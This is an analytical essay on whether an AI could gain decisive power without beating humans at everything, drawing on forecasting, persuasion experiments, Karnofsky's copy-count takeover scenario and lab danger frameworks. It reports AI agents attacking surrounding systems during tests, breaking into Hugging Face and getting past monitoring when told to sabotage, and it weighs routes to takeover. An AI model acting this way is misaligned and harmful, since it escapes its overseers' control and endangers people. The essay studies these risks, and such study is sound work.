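| Very far | 0.05 | 1.90 | 1 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 |

Skill gains 100 times as much at the middle distance as at either end.

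Barak and Edelman apply the same idea to jobs. An engineer or a software developer produces work that other people can judge on its own merits. It may take years to learn whether a company's strategy worked, and the result depends on the reactions of many people who are hard to predict. Barak and Edelman therefore expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other made up entirely of AI. The human can ask the advisers to explain how each recommendation serves a measurable goal, for example how selling a product at a loss would gain market share. People can often follow an explanation they could never have found themselves, as undergraduates do when they learn quantum mechanics. The all-AI firm would therefore have a large advantage only if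 the best strategies had no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that can be understood only by working through an enormous tree of moves and replies. Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies work outside games, because too much happens that the tree doesn't include.

They also expect developers to have trouble training an AI to plan far ahead. If each step of a plan has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end, a system will finish a 100-step plan about 37 percent of the time, but a 1,000-step plan only about once in 23,000 attempts. On the longer plan, it would almost never get the reward it needs to learn from. A system learning to run a company also couldn't repeat a year to try a different decision, the way a chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move. This is a reason to think good long-term planners will be hard to build, but it doesn't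 limit what such a planner could do.

### Planning without seeing far ahead

One reader of the essay objected that science also needs long plans. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, but the outline was not obviously useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. The reader added that many companies think mostly about the next quarter, and many politicians about the next election.

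This objection weakens Barak and Edelman's way of sorting jobs more than it does their argument about prediction. A proof may take decades, but the theorem doesn't change in the meantime, so a long project doesn't always require predicting far ahead. An AI's plan could run for years without much guesswork if most of its steps were technical.

How far ahead skill helps also depends on the forecaster. The forecaster in the table knows only today's temperature, and someone who can also see a storm approaching will have an advantage for more distant days. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters, the best in the field, could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Ability may not explain all of this fivefold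 difference, because superforecasters also differ from other volunteers in effort, but it suggests that the useful horizon is not fixed.

Small advantages can also add up without long-range forecasts. A chess engine usually looks only part of the way to the end of the game, picks the move that leads to the best position, and repeats this every turn. Similarly, a company that gains 1 percent on an equal rival every quarter will be about 49 percent larger after ten years, even if neither can forecast more than three months ahead.

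A strategist can also act to make the future easier to predict. A farmer who can't forecast rain can install irrigation, and a manufacturer who can't forecast the price of steel can sign a ten-year contract. A good pinball player doesn't know where the ball will be in a minute, but keeps it where the flippers can control it. The horizon argument is weak here because it treats planning mainly as prediction. But opponents are harder to control than a water supply, because they can act at random or watch what the strategist does and correct for it, which takes less foresight than the original plan.

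Another reader pointed out that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that people can't match. That is a fair reply to the claim that no such strategy exists, but it gives no reason to think that one does.

### The best player in town

Chess has a ceiling, because the rules allow only a finite number of positions and no player can do better than perfect play. But the ceiling is high enough for machines to be far ahead of people. Barak and Edelman acknowledge that even the best human players can no longer seriously compete with software on an ordinary laptop. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and an engine could still beat engines alone. But Barak and Edelman knew of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, presumably because the person would add nothing.

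Yudkowsky's parable uses chess to attack the habit of taking the best human for the limit. Mr. Humman, an amateur in a small town, believes that he has reached the "top tier", where players have different strengths and nobody is really better than anybody else. He gives himself a 40 percent chance against a visiting International Master, Mr. Assi, who has a rating of about 2400. Chess ratings predict results from the gap between two players:

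expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

where the gap is how far the weaker player is behind. An expected score of 40 percent means a gap of about 70 points, so Humman would need a rating of 2330. He is nowhere near it. He loses to Assi, who is playing two other people and editing an essay at the same time, and blames luck.

Humman then offers to play as Assi's partner, since every player has weaknesses that another could cover. He is right about the weaknesses, but in nearly every position where Assi would go wrong, Humman would do worse. He concedes only that Assi is faster.

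When the conversation later turns to superintelligence, Humman similarly argues that nothing can be truly smarter than a person because intelligence isn't a single scale. A woman named Tessa asks whether the same argument would prove that he is no smarter than a squirrel. She also points out that the human brain has to fit through a woman's hips at birth and run on 20 watts, limits that don't apply to a computer the size of a building.

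The parable is a good answer to anyone who treats the human record as a natural limit, but few sceptics do. Some readers found Humman too ridiculous to be convincing, although one replied that researchers at a leading AI company make an argument much like his offer of a partnership. Barak and Edelman begin by assuming that AI will far exceed people in many fields. An informed sceptic is more likely to name particular tasks and argue that people are near the limit in those.

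### Forecasting

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI has far surpassed people at chess, but they expect this to happen in relatively few real-world tasks. In many others, including forecasting and persuasion, they argue that chance causes most of the error and people already perform close to the best possible level. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes the passage.

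Forecasting has a limit. Under the squared penalty from the Good Judgment Project, even a perfect forecaster averages 0.21 on events with a true chance of 70 percent. Someone who says 80 percent averages 0.22, and someone who says 50 percent averages 0.25, so a perfect forecaster does only slightly better than a competent one on such a question.

But the probability a forecaster should give an event depends on what they have found out. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes how Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one tournament question. If information like that justifies raising a forecast from 70 to 95 percent, the lowest possible average penalty falls from 0.21 to about 0.05. Some of the error that looks unavoidable to a person with one evening for research may therefore be avoidable for a system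 that can do a week's research in half an hour.

AI forecasters improved quickly during 2026. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI might pass them by mid-2027. In the spring Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions, people took the first two places and an AI came third. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems level with superforecasters on its own changing set of questions. On 5 September, an AI won the summer Cup, with other AIs second and fifth and people third and fourth. During the tournament, forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of an AI victory at 15 percent.

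A tournament with so few questions involves a lot of luck. Preseen's system, which had come third in the spring, was in 40th place partway through the summer. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written before the September result, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. The 2026 results therefore show that AI has caught up with the best individual forecasters, but not that it has reached a ceiling or clearly surpassed them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, describes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. For forecasting, "soon to be" is the safer description, because the 2026 results don't include the test that the prediction stresses, against teams of trained people with tools of their own.

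We would expect AI to draw level with people whether it is approaching a limit that people have already reached or is on its way past them. If people are near the limit, AI scores should now level off. But if AI models keep gaining about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's scale, they should be well beyond the best professionals by the summer of 2027. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* calls forecasting a test case for other skills and predicts a decisive answer within two years.

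There is some evidence that AI has room to improve at forecasting. *Tetlock Among the Machines* reports that AI forecasters are sometimes too confident and can't open some web pages that people can read. AI also seems weaker at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still rate AI below top superforecasters on these. Leaders need answers to such questions more than to ordinary ones, because choosing a policy means comparing what would happen with it and without it.

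Narayanan and Kapoor have since said that their thesis doesn't depend on particular predictions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that its core is a causal account of how AI and society affect each other. That account could still hold if their prediction about forecasting failed. But they based the prediction on their view of human abilities, and that view would be hard to keep if AI became much better than people at forecasting.

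### Persuasion

Barak and Edelman also doubted that superior intelligence would make an AI a master manipulator. They wrote that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone, or a child out of a toy, knows that being smarter helps little. Persuasion is easier to study in adults and strangers, because researchers can measure their opinions before and after a conversation.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy, discussed it by text with a person or a leading AI model, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

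The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best of the selected groups. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies and had about eight hours of paid research time. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
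|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary volunteers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a tournament of 1,154 volunteers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In Hackenburg and colleagues' first two experiments, which involved 275 human persuaders, even the best individual's estimated effect was 4 points below the AI's. AI is now better than the best humans at persuading strangers by text, at least among the kinds of expert they recruited. Experienced negotiators or politicians might do better than those experts, and so might a friend whom the listener trusts.

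Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap, partly by giving 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards the debaters made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance. They were still about 4 points behind the AI.

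Slowing down the AI worked much better. It normally wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This partly supports the sceptics, because the AI seems to have been no better than an expert at choosing what to say in fifty words. But a real opponent would have no reason to slow down, and Mr. Humman lost even though he made the same concession about Assi's speed.

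The experiments contain a sign of flattening. Across the human and AI groups, persuasion rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of checkable claims. Slowing the AI cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 and its effect by 4.2 points, which works out at about 2.6 points for each doubling. If the pattern continued, another 10 points would take about 540 claims. (The slower AI differed in other ways too, so claims may not explain the whole effect.)

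Nobody could read that many in a short chat. Six of the AI's messages contain nearly 1,800 words, which take about seven minutes to read at 240 words a minute, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The reader's time therefore limits how much an AI can gain by writing more, however capable it is. It could still gain by choosing better claims or by talking to the same person again.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI was still ahead, but a single conversation had little lasting effect on opinions.

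On persuasion, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. The fourth experiment comes closest to testing this. After talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional fundraisers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

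That is more than three times as much, and the money was real. But giving a few pence to a children's charity is a small sacrifice that many donors are glad to make. The result is much weaker evidence about whether an AI could persuade someone to hand over their savings or a password, so the prediction remains largely untested.

### Businesses and war games

The horizon argument is about leaders, so the most direct test would be to let AI run companies for years. Bets on prediction markets are a partial substitute, since they involve real money and opponents who want to win. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million over seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, has gained a more ordinary 6 percent since June on a $100,000 portfolio.

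The larger gain is known because it is so unusual, so it is weak evidence of how AI traders usually do. It was also only the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. The developer did reach a ceiling, though. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that he said he could not repeat the gain, because his AI had already taken the easy money and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. Another gain of the same proportion would have brought him more than $100 billion. The size of the market sets this limit, and it would stop a human trader too.

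Sceptics disagree among themselves about AI chief executives. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan foresaw executives leaving most or all of a company's big decisions to AI. This is close to the arrangement that Barak and Edelman thought boards would reject. It doesn't require superhuman foresight, because a system only as good as a capable executive could be worth using if it were much cheaper.

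Barak and Edelman's two firms would make a fair contest, but a single contest would prove little because luck affects business so much. Even if the all-AI firm won 60 percent of the time, researchers would need about 190 pairs of firms for a four-in-five chance of distinguishing its advantage from luck. Each pair might have to compete for a decade before the strategies produced results.

Simulated companies and war games run much faster than real companies and wars, but their designers have to decide in advance how customers or enemy commanders will react. An AI that wins a thousand simulated wars has only shown that it can win under the designer's assumptions. It may have found a brilliant strategy or a flaw in the rules, and only a real opponent could reveal which. Repeated defeats would be just as hard to interpret, so a war game alone can't show that strategic skill has a ceiling or that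 an AI would command real forces better than anyone has before.

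## Would an AI have to be best at everything to gain decisive power?

Generals and chief executives get almost everything done through other people. Patel based his May 2026 essay on this point. He wrote that Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate and the government gives him authority, not because his brain is the best planner on Earth.

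Patel thinks games mislead us about power because they are designed to reward strategic reasoning and little else. That is true of Go but less true of Diplomacy, his other example, which players win by making alliances and breaking them at the right moment. Outside games, he argues, power comes mostly from having the trust and authority to make many people work together. Companies currently make AI smarter by training it on tasks customers pay for, such as coding, and skill at those tasks is only loosely related to power.

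He accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives a politician has, but he doesn't expect them to come as a by-product of better coding. He favours the contingent explanation over the deep one, in the terms Epoch AI used for benchmark scores.

Patel also suggested that extreme power might correlate even less with abstract reasoning than with height. The heads of Sweden's largest firms stood out more for cognitive ability than for height, which doesn't fit his suggestion, although running a company is not quite the kind of power he had in mind.

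### Clever people and clever countries

Patel argues that intelligence matters much more for a society than for a single career. Citing the economist Garett Jones, he writes that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a country's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the country does. He attributes the difference to spillovers, because people in smarter societies save more, cooperate more and can organise projects as complicated as a space shuttle. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and was buried in an unmarked grave, but Britain had many people like him and built a global empire.

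Critics dispute the national figures because the best-known collection, by the psychologist Richard Lynn and his co-authors, relies on small, unrepresentative samples for many poorer countries. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since rich countries can afford better schooling, food and health care, which raise test scores.

Even with perfect data, a stronger correlation between ability and income across countries than among individuals wouldn't be evidence of spillovers, where people gain from having clever neighbours. If each standard deviation (SD) of ability adds £10,000 to a person's income, and luck typically adds or subtracts £40,000, ability and income correlate at only 0.24 among individuals. In a country of a million people, the luck almost cancels out, so average ability and average income would correlate almost perfectly across such countries, even without spillovers.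 Spillovers would instead make the slope steeper, so that a country whose average ability was 1 SD higher would be richer by more than £10,000 a head.

Patel's conclusion could hold even without the national comparison. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the ordinary capitalist way, and thinks this is more likely than a single AI outthinking everyone. These outcomes are harder to separate than he suggests, because a retailer that chooses better stock, prices and warehouses than its rivals is outthinking them. And if automated firms took over every market, people could lose control of the economy without any AI outwitting a government.

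### Friction

Lindsay (2025), who studies cybersecurity and international affairs at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes a military version of the argument in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*. Commanders repeatedly observe a situation, work out what it means, decide and act. Sensors can already do much of the observing and weapons much of the acting, and AI can fill in missing data. But Lindsay argues that machines can't supply the judgment that guides the whole cycle, including its goals and values. He adds that AI relies on institutions, while war takes place in anarchy, in the international-politics sense that no authority above states can enforce the rules. An AI that needs data centres, electricity and paid staff depends on arrangements that an enemy will try to wreck.

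A human army has that weakness too. The point about judgment is less convincing as a limit on what AI could do. A chess engine can win without understanding why anyone would want to. Someone has to give a system its goal, but the system doesn't need human values to pursue it. Lindsay also thinks there is almost no chance that a single system will exceed people in all areas. Even if he is right, that is reassuring only if gaining power requires superiority in all areas.

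*AI Can't Beat Stupid*, a 2023 essay by Adam Elkus in The New Atlantis, argues that an AI without a body would have to act through people who could misunderstand it, cheat it or betray it. Elkus compares its position to Vladimir Putin's before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned the invasion largely alone, and to learn who would resist and who would collaborate, he depended on informants, spies and officers who told him what he wanted to hear. Software already faces similar trouble, as Uber and Lyft drivers have banded together to trick the companies' software into raising fares. The military theorist Carl von Clausewitz used the word "friction" for the many ways in which the world frustrates a plan, and Elkus complains that in stories of AI takeover, only the humans run into it.

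Elkus grants that none of this refutes the stories. Friction also hampers whoever is resisting, so the outcome of a contest depends partly on which side it hampers more. Putin made enormous errors, yet four years later Patel's essay still described him as one of the most powerful people in the world. An AI that worked through its own copies might avoid part of his problem, since copies with the same goals have less reason to lie to one another, but they would still depend on human sources who have more reason to lie.

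### Copies and specialists

The best people in different fields are usually different people, so humans cover many fields by forming groups. Suppose an organisation can choose from 10,000 people whose ten main abilities correlate at 0.5. The best all-rounder would average about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean across the ten abilities. A team made up of the best person at each ability would have someone about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean in each. Human teams lose some of this advantage because their members have to understand one another and often want different things.

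A reader of Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that human power depends on combining different people's skills. An AI trained on the right data could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's social sense, and then run as thousands of cooperating copies.

Copies of one model add labour, but they don't automatically add abilities, because they start with the same strengths and weaknesses. If each copy has an independent 10 percent chance of finding a flaw in a piece of software, 44 copies have a 99 percent chance of finding one, but if a single copy has no chance, neither do a million. Extra copies also help less when one failure makes later attempts harder. A failed attempt to find a software flaw may go unnoticed, but a failed attempt to bribe a general would put the other generals on their guard.

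Copies tend to make the same mistakes, too. If eleven advisers are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently, their majority vote is wrong only about 1 percent of the time, but if they are copies that always err together, it is wrong 20 percent of the time. To fill a gap in its abilities, a group needs members that differ, such as one company's coding model working with another company's science model, or copies trained differently.

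### Three hundred million remote workers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that numbers could be enough even if no AI were more capable than a person. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, imagined an AI, built around 2036, that could do anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so its developer could afterwards use the same computers to run a great many copies. He assumed 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations per second for each copy:

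10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years

The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and if their number doubled four times, there would be about as many copies as working-age people.

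The number depends heavily on the assumptions. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power and training needed no more, the developer could run only 30 million copies. The forecast that Karnofsky relied on uses that higher figure as its central estimate, but it also expects training to need more computing power, which would raise the number of copies again and delay the date. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, by a self-described non-specialist, expresses doubt that people could manage hundreds of millions of new workers who arrived within about a year, or that the workers would be useful in most parts of the economy. It still describes an AI takeover as plausible, and suggests that one wouldn't need so many copies.

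Karnofsky assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and would coordinate to do it, and asks only whether they could succeed. The same 300 million AI workers would be much less dangerous if they served thousands of employers with competing interests.

### Buying and stealing what is missing

A president doesn't need to understand physics to have nuclear weapons, because the state employs physicists. Karnofsky expects AIs to get help with what they can't do themselves in a similar way. They could make money from research or trading, rent servers by posing as ordinary customers, and recruit people with promises, lies or threats. Those people could own property on the AIs' behalf, and the authorities would have trouble telling these holdings apart from those of any other business.

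An AI that hires people for skills it lacks still has to tell good work from bad. Barak and Edelman argue that people could follow an AI's reasoning without being able to match it, because checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. The same principle would let an AI check a human expert's work in a field where it was weak. Loyalty is harder to check, and even loyal people can give bad information, as Putin's informants did. AI has also persuaded strangers effectively in experiments, but most of the effect faded within months, and a conspirator has to stay committed for longer.

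An AI with stolen access could use computers without being trusted, because a computer usually carries out any order that comes with a valid password, whoever sent it. People may stop obeying once they find out who is giving the orders, so an AI with a minister's password could move money quickly but would struggle to run the ministry for long.

One success can also make the next one easier, as when a fortune made in business pays for a political career. Suppose taking power requires success in five fields, and an AI has a 20 percent chance in each. If the outcomes are independent, it will succeed in all five about once in 3,000 attempts. But stolen files could help it make money, and money could help it recruit allies. If each success raises the chance in the next field to 60 percent, it will succeed in all five about once in 39 attempts, even though its talents are the same in both cases.

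The links can also work against the AI. If the first break-in alerted people and cut the AI's chance in each remaining field to 5 percent, it would succeed in all five fields about once in 800,000 attempts. Its chances therefore depend heavily on whether people notice and how well they can respond.

### People have AI too

Barak and Edelman argue that AI should be compared with humans who have AI of their own, not with unaided humans. An AI with its own long-term plans would face people who use AI for short-term work, such as writing code or designing defences. In their view, humanity loses control only if someone builds a powerful AI with long-term goals and such AIs are far more useful in several key fields than any AI with only short-term goals. Otherwise, people could get the same power from safer tools.

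They doubt that long-term AIs would have such an advantage. Developers may be able to extract the useful parts of a long-term system and run them without its goals. People could also use AI to produce far more software that is mathematically proven to be secure, which would stop human criminals as well. Elkus similarly argues that people facing deceptive machines would have machines of their own that were at least as devious.

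Chess is an awkward precedent because, as Barak and Edelman acknowledge, a human partner probably adds nothing to a modern engine. But defenders could hold their own without adding anything to their tools, as long as those tools are equally good, do what their owners want, and aren't slowed too much by waiting for human approval.

Karnofsky rejects that last condition. He expects companies and governments everywhere to have AI, but in his scenario many of those AIs side with the attackers, so a balance of power among the human owners would not protect anyone. His argument requires AIs from rival developers to share an aim and to cooperate without their owners stopping them. Barak and Edelman's argument requires people to keep control of their AI tools. They argue that there is no reason for a system trained on short tasks to develop long-term goals, though they acknowledge in a footnote that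 it might do so by accident.

Both arguments also depend on how quickly the attacker's lead grows. Suppose the defenders always have the AI that the attacker had six months earlier. If the number of software flaws that AI can find in a day doubles every year, the defenders can find 71 percent as many as the attacker. If it doubles every month, they can find less than 2 percent as many. Even a small gap could be serious, because an attacker may need only one flaw that the defenders haven't fixed.

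Barak and Edelman expect any lead to grow slowly, because better AI has so far needed more data and computing power, which a system can't get just by rewriting its own code. Karnofsky thinks AIs could buy the hardware with their earnings and also research how to run more copies on the machines they already had.

### Danger in one field

AI companies already judge danger separately in each field. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is the company's first model at this level. In one test, it escaped from a well-protected web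 browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

Astra did less well on the tests for the Critical level in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares its scores with provisional marks for that level:

| What the model had to predict | Astra's best score | Provisional mark |
|---|---|---|
| Whether altered gene-therapy viruses assemble properly | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change a protein's function | 0.40 | 0.60 |
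| Which mammals' cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear as viruses and bacterial DNA evolve together (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

On questions about what had gone wrong in biology laboratory procedures, Astra scored 48 percent, compared with an 80th-percentile score of 36 percent among 12 experts with PhDs. OpenAI sets its danger levels by the damage a model could do, so a model can beat most experts on a test in a field and still be below the Critical level for that field.

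Anthropic's CB-1 level concerns known chemical and biological weapons. Its CB-2 level covers models that could replace the very specialised expertise a well-funded team would need to design and deploy a new one. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also judged that the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's research scientists and engineers.

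Judging whether a model has reached CB-2 is becoming harder. In *Claude Fable 5*, which also covers the more capable Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2. But it called this much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about its successor, Mythos 5.1. In *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers wrote that they knew of no automated test for CB-2 that Anthropic had introduced since May 2026.

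In cybersecurity, AI agents have already done harm as a group. METR, which tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that many OpenAI agents had worked together during a hacking test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve security. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its own models' misbehaviour would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

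Such incidents are evidence about whether people can keep control of their tools. OpenAI built tests with decoy targets to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes get past the company's monitoring when researchers told it to carry out sabotage, so it would be harder to catch than the earlier model if it did misbehave.

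OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to people who defend computer systems. If this works, defenders will have better tools than attackers, as Barak and Edelman's argument requires, but only until someone steals the model or a less careful developer catches up.

### Harm, victory and lasting control

An AI that can do serious harm in one field is dangerous even if it is bad at everything else. For example, a system that could shut down hospitals by hacking them would be dangerous even if it were bad at politics. Setting a separate danger level for each field works well for this kind of threat.

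Winning a contest is harder, because the opponents respond. The AI's own abilities, its copies and whatever it could buy or steal would together have to be enough to beat people who have tools of their own. It wouldn't have to be best at everything, just as a country can win a war with the second-best navy. But it would need a way to cover any weakness its opponents could exploit.

Lasting control also requires electricity, spare parts, new chips, and either people who obey or machines that can replace them. If people had a 10 percent chance of regaining control each year, an AI would have about a 12 percent chance of keeping it for 20 years. If they had a 1 percent chance each year, the AI would have about an 82 percent chance. The arguments about trust and friction are strongest for lasting control, because an AI that depends on people needs their cooperation every day.

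Killing everyone would end human resistance without the AI having to govern anyone, and Karnofsky counts this as a form of defeat. A sufficiently terrible biological weapon might kill everyone, so extreme ability in a single field could be enough. But an AI that still depended on people to run the power stations would soon shut down too, so if it wanted to survive, it would have to wait until machines could do that work. An AI that didn't care about surviving would not have that reason to wait, and neither would a person who used an AI to make the weapon.
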